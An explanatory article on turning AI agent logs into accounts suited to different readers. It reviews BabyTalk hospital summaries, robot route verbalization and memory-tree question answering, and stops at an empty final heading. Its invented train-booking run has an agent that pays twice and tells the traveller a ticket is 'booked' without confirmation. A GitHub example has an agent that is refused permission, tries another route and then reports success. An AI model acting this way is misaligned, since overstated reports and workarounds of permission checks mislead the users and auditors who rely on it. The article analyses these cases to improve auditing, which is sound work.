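# Turning AI Logs and Model Traces into Written Accounts of What a System Did and Why

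## What a written account of an AI system's behaviour is made from

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a task, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, and reads what they return until it stops. Each run leaves a record that is often long and mostly meaningless to the person who set the task. That person wants a few sentences on what the system did and why. A developer looking for a fault, or an auditor checking whether the system followed its instructions, wants a different account of the same run.

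Since the 1980s, researchers in *natural language generation*, the field that studies how to produce text from data, have built programs that turn tables of numbers into stock-market summaries, weather forecasts and football reports. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people explain events to one another. Both kinds of research can help with writing accounts of an AI system's behaviour, but part of the source material is text in which the system describes itself, a problem that doesn't arise with weather forecasts.

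Consider an invented run, in which a traveller asks an agent to book a train under a price limit. The software around the agent writes ten lines:

```
01  09:00:02  task      Leeds to London, Fri 16 Oct, arrive by 11:00, limit £60
02  09:00:05  search    14 trains returned
03  09:00:06  filter    2 trains meet time and price: 07:15 £58, 08:15 £54
04  09:00:11  select    08:15, £54
05  09:00:14  pay       £54, card ending 4410
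06  09:00:44  error     payment timed out, outcome unknown
07  09:00:46  pay       £54, card ending 4410
08  09:00:49  result    payment accepted, booking request B-2207 queued
09  09:00:52  message   sent to traveller, 9 words
10  09:00:52  end       status: success
```

Just before line 4, the agent wrote, "The 08:15 is the cheaper of the two, so I'll take it." Its message at line 9 reads, "Your 08:15 train to London is booked for £54." The agent also had a tool for checking whether a booking is confirmed, but no line shows a call to it.

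### What each kind of record can answer

The ten lines are a *log*, the part of the record that software writes automatically as actions happen, without the AI system writing any of it. The log, the inputs, the full tool results and the agent's own texts together make up the *execution trace*, the time-ordered record of one run. The remark about the cheaper train is part of the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The nine-word message is a *self-report*, in which an agent describes its own finished work.

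Real files often mix these. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) is a dataset of logs from agents that do automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its job logs mix the agent's messages with lines written by software. In one job, an agent tries to publish a summary of a reported issue, and the system denies it permission to run the command. The agent then says it will try a different approach and later reports that it has published the summary. The denial comes from the software, but the report of success is the agent's own statement, so anyone who needs to be sure should check the issue. These logs can also give the prompt file's path and size without its text, so a job log can lack the instructions the agent was following.

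*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in a trace by how they came to exist. Software emits some during the run (*instrumented*), a person or a model adds others afterwards by judgement (*inferred*), and the agent asserts others about itself (*declared*). The survey rates declared links as the weakest. Line 8 of the train log is instrumented. The remark about the cheaper train is declared, so it shows the reason the agent gave, not the computation that picked the train.

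The log records what happened, and the chain of thought contains the system's stated reason. The cause of the choice is harder to establish. Suppose the agent takes whichever train is last in the list. It would have taken the 08:15 at any price, and its stated reason would still agree with line 3. To find out whether price or list position determined the choice, somebody has to swap the prices, run the agent again, preferably many times, and check whether the choice follows the price. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review that draws on more than 250 social-science publications, ranks explanatory questions in this way. A *what* question asks for facts, a *how* question requires reasoning about interventions, and a *why* question requires imagining alternatives to what happened.

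Writing "because" between two log lines makes a causal claim that their order alone does not establish. If line 6 records a payment timeout and line 7 records a second payment two seconds later, most readers will conclude that the timeout made the agent pay again. Wang and colleagues do not treat time order as a link at all. If the surrounding software resends every payment that times out, the causal claim is true by design and the software can log it. If the model decided to pay again, the claim is an inference, and testing it requires something like a replay without the timeout.

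Two other kinds of record give more direct evidence about causes. A *feature attribution* measures how much one input to a model raised or lowered a particular prediction. Lenders can compute one for each input to a model that scores loan applications. *Internal activations* are the values that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers can alter them and see whether the output changes, which is about the most direct evidence of a cause that such records can provide. Both kinds of record consist of numbers, so someone has to decide what a number or pattern of numbers represents before describing it in words, and that decision can be wrong.

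### From data to sentences

Generation researchers traditionally split the work of turning data into text into stages. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, list six tasks, from choosing the content to producing the grammar. For sensor readings and event logs, Reiter (2007), in *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, put analysis in front of them. As Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, describes that design, one module finds patterns in the raw signal and the next looks for causal and other relations between the patterns. On the train log, the whole sequence looks like this:

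1. Interpreting the data. Lines 5 to 8 are a single effort to pay, and line 7 repeats line 5. No line states this.
2. *Content selection*, the decision about which events or facts enter the text and which stay out. Do the 14 search results matter to anyone?
3. Document structuring. The text can follow the clock, or it can open with the unconfirmed booking because that is what the reader must act on.
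4. Merging sentences. Gatt and Krahmer's example is a footballer's three goals, each with its own sentence and its time to the second, which become one sentence about three goals in under three minutes. It reads far better, and the exact times are gone.
5. Choosing words and references. "The first payment failed" claims more than line 6 does, since the outcome is unknown. "The 08:15" identifies the train for a traveller; a support engineer needs "B-2207".
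6. Producing grammatical text, with the right tense, agreement and word order.

Gatt and Krahmer observe that the early decisions depend closely on the application, while programmers can reuse solutions to the late ones almost anywhere. Mistakes in the early decisions can also make an account of an AI system badly wrong even when it reads well.

A language model that receives the log and a request for a summary decides all at once what counts as an event, what to keep, what to put first and how strong a verb to use, and nobody sees these decisions separately. In systems that map data directly to text, a single model handles every step implicitly, according to van Miltenburg and Lin's *Natural Language Generation* (2025). The prompt can leave all of these decisions to the model. A baseline prompt in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) reads "Write a plain text description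 of this data" and adds only that the model should output nothing else.

A prompt can make some of these choices explicit. One in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tells the model to express every given fact, add nothing, infer nothing and preserve all numbers, in a sentence or two. This fixes content selection, since everything goes in, and rules out interpretation, but leaves order, merging and most of the wording implicit. The rule suits an input of a few facts but not a trace of several thousand lines, where a readable text must leave out nearly everything and the point may be a relation, such as the repeated payment, that no single line contains.

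How often a model gets these hidden decisions wrong depends heavily on the model. In a 2024 experiment by Kasner and Dušek, 76 to 86% of the texts from several open models contained at least one factual or semantic error, although the prose was generally fluent (cited in Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026, *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*). Those models had seven billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The more useful finding is that fluent text can still contain errors. By contrast, van Miltenburg and Lin describe older rule-based programs as tending to be accurate but stiff.

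### Narrative, and what people expect of an explanation

A *narrative* orders events in time and links them by goals and causes. For example, the agent's goal was to book a seat that reached London by 11:00 for at most £60. It tried to pay, but the payment timed out, so it paid again. A list of facts in time order is not a narrative without those links. A narrative also needs something unexpected to happen. If the first payment had gone through and been confirmed, the whole account would be "the agent booked the 08:15".

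The same ingredients appear in Miller's review of how people explain things in everyday life. Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened *rather than* something else, and the answer depends on the alternative. The system chose the 08:15 over the 07:15 because it was £4 cheaper, and over later trains because none of them met both the arrival time and the limit.

People also select which causes to mention. A story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, used in a well-known psychology experiment, contains over 20 events and 30 causes by one count, but a normal explanation cites only one or two. People prefer abnormal causes to normal ones. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. People also tend to prefer deliberate acts to accidents. When an action fails,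 their preference shifts from goals towards mechanisms and missing preconditions, because nobody intends to fail. So when an agent makes an error, "the payment service did not answer in time" is a more useful explanation than "the agent was trying to pay".

Explanations are also addressed to someone. The explainer guesses what that person already believes and leaves out what they can take for granted.

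Miller's conclusions need care here because he defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and excludes accounts of "what happened", which are much of what people want from an agent's trace. Not all philosophers accept the claim about contrast, either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories could accommodate the point anyway. Even if Ruben is right, a writer who knows which alternative the reader has in mind knows which facts to look for.

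### One run, three readers

*Context*, for an account of this kind, covers the reader, the reader's question, the decision at stake and what the reader already knows. Its effect on content can be large. Gkatzia reports that lecturers and students disagree about what makes a good summary of a student's progress, with the same data in front of them. Here is the train run for the traveller:

> You may not have a ticket yet. The agent chose the 08:15 to London on Friday 16 October and paid £54 on the second attempt, but it stopped without checking that the booking was confirmed. The first attempt may also have charged you. You can check for a confirmation, and for two payments of £54 on your card.

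For the developer:

> The first payment call timed out after 30 seconds with its outcome unknown (lines 5–6). Two seconds later the run sent an identical call (line 7) without checking the state of the first. The second call returned a queued request, B-2207 (line 8). The agent never called the confirmation tool, and the software still recorded success (line 10).

For the auditor:

> The instruction set a limit of £60 (line 1), and the fare of £54 was within it (line 4). The agent submitted two payments of £54 (lines 5 and 7). The service accepted one (line 8); the outcome of the other is unknown (line 6). If both went through, the traveller paid £108. The agent then told the traveller that the train was booked (line 9), but the log contains no confirmation of a booking.

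The bracketed line numbers, which the traveller does not need, are *evidence pointers*, references from a statement to the exact place in the record that supports it.

| | Traveller | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do I have a ticket? | Where did the run go wrong? | Did the agent keep to its instructions and report correctly? |
| Decision | Whether to chase the booking | What to change in the software | Whether to let the agent pay unsupervised |
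| Already knows | The trip and the limit | The tools and the code | The rules, not this run |
| Selects | Train, price, payments, what to do next | Timeout, repeat call, missing lookup, final status | Limit, fare, both payments, the agent's message |
| Omits | The limit, the timings, the final status | The route, the fare, the message | The search, the 30-second wait, the final status |

None of the three versions includes the 07:15 train, so a traveller who wanted to know why the agent had not picked an earlier departure would need a fourth.

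### Faithfulness, plausibility and omission

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an account matches its source, and the word means little until the writer names the source. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) names the trace, aiming for a "trace-faithful" explanation that non-technical users can also inspect. Measured against the log, the agent's self-report is wrong in one word, "booked", which no line supports. Line 8 supports "paid for" and "requested". The remark about the cheaper train is faithful to the log, because £54 is less than £58, but the log doesn't show whether the remark is faithful to the model's computation.

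*Plausibility* is how convincing an account seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The self-report is plausible because it is short and specific, gives the right price, and is what the traveller hoped to hear. Experiments in Miller's review give reason to treat a reader's approval as poor evidence that an account is faithful. Participants preferred one simple cause to a combination of causes even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely, though the figures weakened the preference. In another study, people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a more probable explanation of a restaurant visit than either half alone, although two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is on its own.

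An *omission* is something in the record that the account leaves out. The self-report omits the timeout and the second payment. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* uses a language model as a judge to check whether the text leaves out any input fact, and a separate check looks for additions. By that standard, all three accounts above fail on omission, and "booked" is an addition. The standard suits a text that should contain everything, but in a summary, whether an omission matters depends on the reader's question. The traveller doesn't need to know about the £60 limit, but the auditor's version would be useless without it. Van Miltenburg and Lin note that no system that selects content can give the whole truth.

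Leaving things out still has drawbacks. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received explanations of a song recommender that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and prompted the most requests for clarification. Complete but partly incorrect explanations helped people understand the system better but lowered their trust in it. The researchers advised designers to be correct, to be complete and not to overwhelm people, although the last two goals conflict.

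The definition of omission doesn't cover the most serious fact about the train run, which is that the agent never looked up the confirmation. The log has no line about the missing lookup, so an account that reproduced all ten lines would still fail to mention it. Only someone who knows what a proper booking involves will notice the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can detect missing information, treats this ability as distinct from recalling what is present. The models of mid-2025 did poorly at it, but they did substantially better when the testers put a placeholder where the content was missing. The equivalent in the train log would be an eleventh line, written by the software at the end of the run, that reads "confirmation lookup: not called".

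## How the BabyTalk system wrote summaries of hospital monitoring data

A premature baby in intensive care generates a megabyte or more of data a day, and staff have to use it to decide what to do next. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which medical staff were more likely to choose the right treatment from a written summary than from a graph. But people had written those summaries, and some had taken several hours, which is too long for use on a ward. BabyTalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, tried to produce such summaries automatically.

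The project's first system, BT-45, turned about 45 minutes of data into a few paragraphs for the doctors and nurses at the cot. Its programmers gave it pattern detectors, rules about medical importance and a catalogue of medical concepts instead of a language model, so you can follow a fact through the system and see where it changed or disappeared.

### Four steps from readings to sentences

In one recording, the oxygen level in a baby's blood fell at 13:50. Over the next twenty minutes, staff raised the oxygen supply, lowered it again and tried three times to insert a line into a vein. The event record for those minutes comes to this:

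```
13:51  oxygen supply -> 50%
13:52  incubator -> 36.4 C
13:53  vein line: try
13:57  vein line: out
13:58  vein line: try
14:00  vein line: out
14:03  oxygen supply -> 45%
14:08  vein line: try
14:09  vein line: out
```

Sensors were also recording heart rate, blood pressure, two temperatures and several measures of blood gases every second.

BabyTalk first analyzed the signals, using algorithms that searched each sensor channel for shapes such as spikes and sudden drops. They found the fall in oxygen saturation to 65%. A separate sensor on the skin, which estimates the pressure of oxygen in the blood, showed a drop to 8.1, a jump to about 19 and a drop to 9.3.

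The next step, data interpretation, turned these shapes and records into medical events. BT-45 found three attempts and three removals close together and replaced them with one event, LINE-INSERTION-PROCESS-FAILED, lasting from 13:53 to 14:09. It rated events for medical importance and looked for causal links between them, such as one between the fall in blood oxygen and the higher oxygen setting a minute later. It also classed the reading of 19 as a sensor fault because 19 is very high for that channel.

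In document planning, BT-45 then selected what to mention, mostly by importance. It dropped most of the spikes in oxygen and carbon dioxide, including the jump to 19. In the last step, realisation, it put what was left into English. The six line records became "There were 3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53." One sentence reported the fall in saturation, and the next began "As a result" and gave the new oxygen setting.

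No entry in the record gives a reason for the change at 13:51. BT-45 supplied the reason from its medical knowledge. It is probably right, since low blood oxygen is an obvious reason to raise the oxygen supply, but the finished text states it with the same certainty as the recorded reading of 65.

### Testing the summaries on doctors and nurses

To test whether such texts were helpful, the BabyTalk team recruited 35 junior and senior nurses and doctors. The team's medical collaborators had picked 24 recordings and listed 18 types of action, from changing a nappy to ordering an X-ray. For each recording, they classed every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and named one appropriate action as the main target. They also wrote a summary of each recording, and were told to leave out explicit medical interpretation.

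Every participant saw eight recordings as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as BT-45 text, each with some background on the baby. They had three minutes per recording to tick the actions they would take. The score was the share of the appropriate actions they ticked minus the share of the inappropriate ones, so ticking every box would score zero. For the recording above, the collaborators classed four actions as appropriate, two as neutral and twelve as inappropriate, so a nurse who ticked two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42.

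The human texts did best, with a mean of 0.39. BT-45's texts scored 0.34 and the graphs 0.33, a difference that was not significant. *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2010), the detailed report on the experiment, describes decisions from the computer text as at least as good as those from the graphs. That is a respectable result for BT-45, because the staff used graphs like these at work. The differences were largest among junior nurses, and van der Meulen's team suggests that such texts might especially help inexperienced staff.

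The comparison with the human summaries is less reliable because the group that wrote them also decided which actions were right. Even without explicit interpretation, the writers may have chosen facts that pointed towards those actions.

The human advantage came almost entirely from three kinds of recording:

| Main target action | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
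| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust CPAP (breathing support by air pressure) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Clear airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Reiter and colleagues also measured how much the events mentioned in the human and BT-45 texts overlapped. The overlap was low, averaging 0.21, where 1 means identical sets. But BT-45 texts that shared more events with the human texts did not have scores significantly closer to theirs. This suggests that resemblance to an expert's account may be a poor way to grade a generated one.

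### Where the text failed as a story

The recording with the three failed line attempts belongs to the first row of the table. Several of its sensor readings were false, and the right response was to adjust the equipment. BT-45's rules gave false readings low importance, so its text left out the problem that staff needed to fix. The human summary reported the spikes and noted "several episodes of artefact in the oxygen saturation trace". Reiter and colleagues say they deliberately chose a rather poor BT-45 text as their example. They point out that the same rule would have been correct if the baby had needed treatment, so choosing which events to report requires a rough idea of what is wrong. They consider having BT-45 diagnose the problem first, but doubt whether that is feasible or even desirable.

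Leaving out the jump to 19 also made the text seem contradictory. It said that the skin sensor's reading decreased to 8.1 and then, two sentences later, that it decreased to 9.3. Participants complained that this made no sense. BT-45 had correctly identified that the jump was not a real change in the baby's blood, but readers needed to know about it to understand how the reading could then drop to 9.3. Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of *continuity*, by analogy with film scenes that must fit together even if they were shot weeks apart. The human text had a similar error, a temperature that "falls" from 35.4 to 35.7, but nobody complained. Reiter and colleagues guess that readers notice such errors when the two statements are close together, both on the page and in time.

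BT-45 also ordered events less clearly than the human writer did, because it planned its text mainly by importance and cause. Its last paragraph covers the line attempts and several sensor changes before the sentence "Previously the baby had been examined." The human writer described events in chronological order, with the examination at 13:50.

Grouping events into one larger event could subtly mislead readers about timing, because BT-45 dated every group by its start. This did little harm when the program reported three failed attempts to insert a line "at 13:53". But if the last attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, the program would have written "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully". Readers would then think the line was inserted 15 minutes earlier than it was, even though the underlying data were correct. A summary of an AI agent's retries could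 easily make the same mistake.

In the temperature and no-action recordings, the BT-45 texts lacked an overview. One gave the core temperature as 36.4 and the toe temperature as 34.0, and a paragraph later reported that the toe temperature had fallen to 33.4. The human version begins "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down over the 45 minutes". The facts are nearly the same, but the human writer treats the two temperatures as one system and describes the whole period. Across all 24 recordings, the BT-45 texts had 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts. Readers also need to be told when little has happened, and BT-45 was poor at detecting slow trends. In the line-insertion recording, it reported a heart rate that stayed at around 151, while the human writer saw a steady rise from 140 to 165.

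Two discourse analysts from Edinburgh, Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, compared some of BT-45's texts with human ones and judged the human texts much better as narratives, chiefly because they linked related events into a coherent whole. They also noted that BT-45's texts had no conclusion. Reiter and colleagues agreed, and came to see the faults they had found as problems with narrative.

They reached that view by examining the texts after the experiment. They did not fix the narrative and rerun the test, so the claim that better stories would have led to better decisions is a reasonable guess. The printed human summary is also a rather dry story. It contains no "because" or "as a result", and BT-45's version is more explicit about causes. The human writer began by describing the whole period, kept to time order, put related readings side by side and ended with the baby's state.

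### The same babies, described for nurses and for parents

The BabyTalk team later built two systems for other readers. One, BT-Nurse, wrote summaries for the handover between nursing shifts, covering only breathing and circulation. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-month trial on a ward at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Nurses found 90% of the summaries understandable, 59% helpful and 70% accurate, which is low accuracy for a handover document. The hospital's software had stored much of the data for display on a screen, which made it hard for a program to interpret. The team thought a version fit for routine use would take considerable engineering.

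BT-Family wrote for the parents. *Generating Affective Natural Language for Parents of Neonatal Infants* (Mahamood and Reiter, 2011) includes extracts from both systems' reports on one baby, John. The report for the nurse covers a twelve-hour shift. It lists current problems, including confirmed bacterial sepsis, then gives blood gas results and notes "some desaturations" and slow heart rates. The report for the parents covers 24 hours that overlap with that shift, but does not mention the sepsis. It says that John was stable, that he has gained weight since last week (in grams, then in pounds and ounces) and that he now needs only 21% oxygen, the same as normal air. It also names the nurses who looked after him and mentions his visitors.

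BT-Nurse's planner selected events above an importance threshold and opened each paragraph with one of them. BT-Family's planner went through fixed topics: weight, breathing, feeding and tubes. It added explanations of the equipment and reassuring sentences, and it reported a trend only if parents would see it as good or stable. If a baby had lost weight, the report would give the current weight without comparing it to the previous week's.

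Such a report can give too cheerful a picture even if every sentence is faithful to the record. Mahamood and Reiter have a serious reason for the design, since parents under severe stress may be unable to absorb much information. But they also cite evidence that parents who suspect they are not hearing everything may lose hope or assume the worst, which is a reason not to hide bad trends.

The researchers had planned to adjust the tone to each parent's stress, which the system predicted from thirteen items in the baby's record. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the stress that eight mothers reported in questionnaires. This didn't affect the choice of tone, because all the recipients in the evaluation preferred the texts with the emotional additions, whatever their predicted stress. Their preference doesn't show that they understood their child's condition better.

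### Reiter's four challenges since language models

A decade after BT-45, Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, applied these lessons to software that explains the reasoning of AI systems. His main example is a risk calculator that gives John, a 67-year-old smoker, a 6% chance of lung cancer within six years. He sets out four unsolved problems:

- Narrative: how to turn a calculation that weighs many inputs at once into a few linked messages.
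- Vague language: when to write "a minor amount" and not a number, without the reader taking it to mean something else.
- Data quality: how to tell users that gaps in the input or biases in the training data make a result less reliable.
- Evaluation: how to find out cheaply, but reliably, whether an explanation helps people spot a system's mistakes or trust its advice.

Language models have made the writing part of the first problem easy. Any current model can write that John is at risk because he has smoked a pack a day for 50 years, even though his family has no history of the disease. It can also rewrite the sentence for a doctor or for John's daughter, whereas BabyTalk needed separate planners for different readers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a recent project in Taiwanese hospitals with a similar purpose to BT-Nurse. The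 team wrote one prompt for each section of the handover document to have the model extract, summarise, translate and format patient data into a draft.

The links in the story may not be true. Reiter concedes that the version with "because" and "even though" is not the most accurate description of the calculator, which doesn't sort its inputs into good and bad. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a similar danger in current systems, where a language model may present a feature attribution as a cause. BT-45's links came from rules that a doctor could read and correct, but a language model's "because" has no such rule behind it, so making sure the links are true has probably become harder.

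BT-Family's trend descriptions followed a written definition of a good or stable trend. Language models use vague words like "mild" and "stable" fluently, but they have no such definition unless someone puts one in the prompt.

Data quality has changed least. Reiter's example is a cancer model built on American patients and applied to a woman from Delhi who grew up malnourished in heavily polluted air. A language model that receives only her inputs and score can't report where the training data came from, so someone has to record that and pass it on. Missing inputs are easier to report, as long as the calculator marks John's family history as unknown and doesn't silently fill in a value.

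Language models can now grade text cheaply, but Reiter also wanted evaluation to be reliable. Clinical projects still ask clinicians to help with evaluation. Nurses reviewed the Taiwanese drafts for relevance and completeness while the team revised the prompts, and *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* grades neonatal intensive care summaries field by field against a clinician-defined rubric. Such a rubric can show whether a summary has the right contents. The BT-45 experiment instead tested whether readers made better decisions, which required 35 clinicians and an agreed list of right answers for every recording.

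## Robots that describe where they went and what they did

The BabyTalk team built a separate system for each kind of reader, but in 2016 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried a single program with adjustable settings. It ran on their CoBots, mobile robots that deliver objects and escort visitors around the university's buildings. A CoBot has no hands, so it asks people nearby to press the elevator buttons. When it arrives at an office, the people there can't tell which route it took or what delayed it without reading its logs. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions that people might ask such a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

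### One route at two settings

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, use the word *verbalization* for turning a robot's experience into language. Their program has three settings:

- *Abstraction* controls the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, level 2 uses angles, distances and times, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses named places such as corridors and kitchens.
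- *Specificity* controls the amount of detail. A "general picture" gives the start, the finish and the totals, a "summary" gives the same for each floor, and a "detailed narrative" covers every stretch of the route.
- *Locality* controls which part of the route the text covers: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.

The program needs a route, which is a list of map points joined by straight lines, and a map on which people have labelled the rooms, corridors and bridges. It then works in five steps:

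1. Choose the vocabulary for the requested abstraction level.
2. Label the points on the route with words from that vocabulary.
3. Cut the route down to the requested locality.
4. Divide the rest into segments, with more segments for higher specificity.
5. Fill in a sentence template for each segment and join the results with "then".

One route ran from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. For a researcher who wanted a detailed account of the whole route at abstraction level 4, the program found seven segments: an office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and another office. Its text begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues with one clause per segment up to office 7416. Someone who had walked beside the robot might only want to know how far they had gone on the seventh floor. With abstraction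 set to level 2, locality to that floor and specificity to general picture, the program wrote "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." This summary leaves out the landmarks named in the longer account, which gives no distances.

Rosenthal and her co-authors tested all 36 combinations of settings on 24 routes and counted the words and numbers in the resulting text. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, summaries 14 to 21 and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries and general pictures were nearly the same length because half the routes stayed on one floor. The counts show that the settings change the text, but the researchers did not ask readers in this test whether they had learned what they wanted to know.

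Some of the program's rules can produce misleading sentences. To avoid repetition, the template for rooms picks "visited" or "passed" at random, but a robot that visited the kitchen presumably stopped there. The level 4 templates cover only places and movement, with no slot for a blocked corridor, a long wait or the person who pressed the elevator button. Their output therefore can't explain to an office worker why the robot was late, although the paper uses that question to motivate the work. The program describes both planned and completed routes from the route plan, so "I passed the kitchen" may be false if the robot didn't follow the plan.

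In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) wants robots to give reasons too, such as having taken a route because it was the shortest. He also notes that labelling a map by hand is impractical in a large or new building. He trained a neural network to recognise from the robot's camera images which floor the robot had reached by elevator, and the network made no mistakes on a new set of test images. If a classifier does make a mistake, though, the robot's account can name the wrong floor, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording.

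### Learning which account a person wants

Few people would ask a robot for an account by naming settings such as "level 4, global, detailed". For *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) collected ordinary requests from 100 people in an online survey. Each page asked how participants would make a certain kind of request, such as asking the robot "to thoroughly recount its path". It then showed a sample answer and asked how they would request the opposite, such as a briefer version. Each person completed twelve pages with two requests per page, giving 2,400 requests in total. The researchers knew what each question was meant to elicit, so they could label the requests automatically.

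They trained simple text classifiers to sort the requests into six classes, a high and a low class for each setting. The best classifier was right 73% of the time. In a sample dialogue, a user asks "exactly" how the robot got there, and the program produces a detailed narrative. The user then asks only about the open area, and the program narrows the locality but keeps the other settings the same. Finally, the user asks for the account in terms of what the robot computed, and the program gives coordinates.

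The second answer in that dialogue contains another misleading sentence, "I started from office 7407", in its account of the open area. The robot actually began its trip at office 7717. When the program shortens a route, it gives the shorter piece its own start and finish, then describes that start with the same template it uses for any other. The answer does open with "Near open area 730", which makes it a little less misleading.

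Seven people then tried the system in 84 exchanges, and the classifier chose the intended class in only 46 of them, or 55%. Accuracy may have dropped from 73% partly because the survey participants had picked up words from the questions, whereas these participants had to use their own words to move the account in a given direction. Perera's team reports that the dialogue gave a correct result in 64% of exchanges, but this includes eight in which the classifier was wrong and the user was satisfied anyway. Users said that the new text matched their expectations in only 40 exchanges and almost matched them in another 12.

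One participant, who was supposed to ask for a shorter description, said "Tell me about your whole path." The program extended its account from the area around an elevator to the entire route, as the participant expected. A language model would probably handle such requests much better than these classifiers, but "tell me more" could still mean more detail, more of the route or plainer words.

### Answering questions about months of activity

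A CoBot's account covers a single trip, but a household robot's owner might ask, "When did you last pick up the milk?", and the robot may have to search weeks of recorded images, joint positions and speech to answer. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that organises these recordings into a *history tree*, in which each level summarises the one below.

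| Level | What it contains | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Images, sound, joint positions, current action and goal | Sensors and control software |
| 1 | Objects in view and how they are placed, such as a cup on a table | Object detectors and rules, or the robot's own software |
| 2 | Events, such as grasping the cup | Rules that start a new event when the scene, action or goal changes or someone speaks |
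| 3 | Goals, each covering several events | Rules that group events by goal |
| 4 and up | Summaries of longer and longer periods | A language model |

Templates supply most of the text at levels 2 and 3, though on the real robot a language model first trims the details of each action. From level 4 upwards, a language model receives a list of summaries in time order, groups related neighbours and writes a summary for each group. It repeats this until a single summary covers everything. If its output is malformed or leaves out an item, the program returns an error message and prompts the model again. This check ensures that every item is assigned to a group, but the group's summary may still omit it.

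To answer a question, the language model starts with only the top summary and its time range. It can open a node to read the summaries underneath, close irrelevant nodes, or search below a node for text similar to the question. If the summaries don't contain the answer, it can have a second model examine the stored images. For the milk question, it might open last week, then Thursday, then the goal "prepare breakfast", and find the grasp among the events. Only a small part of the history is in the model's input at a time, which reduces the computation needed.

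Most of the test data came from TEACh, a collection of recordings in which one person directs another through household tasks in a simulated home. Bärmann's team treated the second person as a robot and joined recordings of about six minutes each into histories of 5 to 100 episodes, the longest covering nearly two months. They generated 100 questions for each history length, such as what the robot did before a certain task or which days it used a certain object. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

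When the system received the true objects and actions from the simulator, it answered 48% of the questions correctly for histories of 5 episodes and 34% for histories of 100. A language model given the whole history as text answered 32% correctly for 5 episodes and 24% for 50. At 50 episodes, its prompt was about a million tokens (usually words or parts of words) long, compared with about ten thousand for the tree. The full history of 100 episodes did not fit into the model's input.

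Results were worse when the system had to identify objects and actions from images. Its action classifier was right 62% of the time, and with histories of 100 episodes the system answered 15% of the questions correctly. A model that used the images directly did better on short histories. With five episodes and the recorded dialogue, it answered 57% correctly, compared with 28% for the tree-based system, presumably because errors and gaps in the tree can hide details that are visible in the images.

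A smaller test used 3.3 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, a real humanoid robot, spread over two months. On 30 hand-written questions, the best version of the tree got 43% right, the same as a model that read the whole history at once, while using far less text. 70% of the tree's answers were at least partly correct, compared with 53% of the other model's. The team counted an answer as partly correct even if it also contained false details, so a user could not simply rely on the correct part. The tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models would probably score higher.

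Bärmann and his co-authors examined 20 wrong or partly wrong answers about ARMAR-7 and found that 19 involved a retrieval problem. In one case, the model opened a record of the robot grasping the milk, but not the record of the last time it did so. Seven of the 20 involved faults in the tree itself, including summaries as vague as "performed various actions". Such summaries can also make retrieval fail. The model decides which nodes to open largely from their summaries, so an event left out of a high-level summary is hard to find even though the full record still exists. Layered summaries of thousands of software agents' runs carry the same risk.

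### Narrating while the robot works

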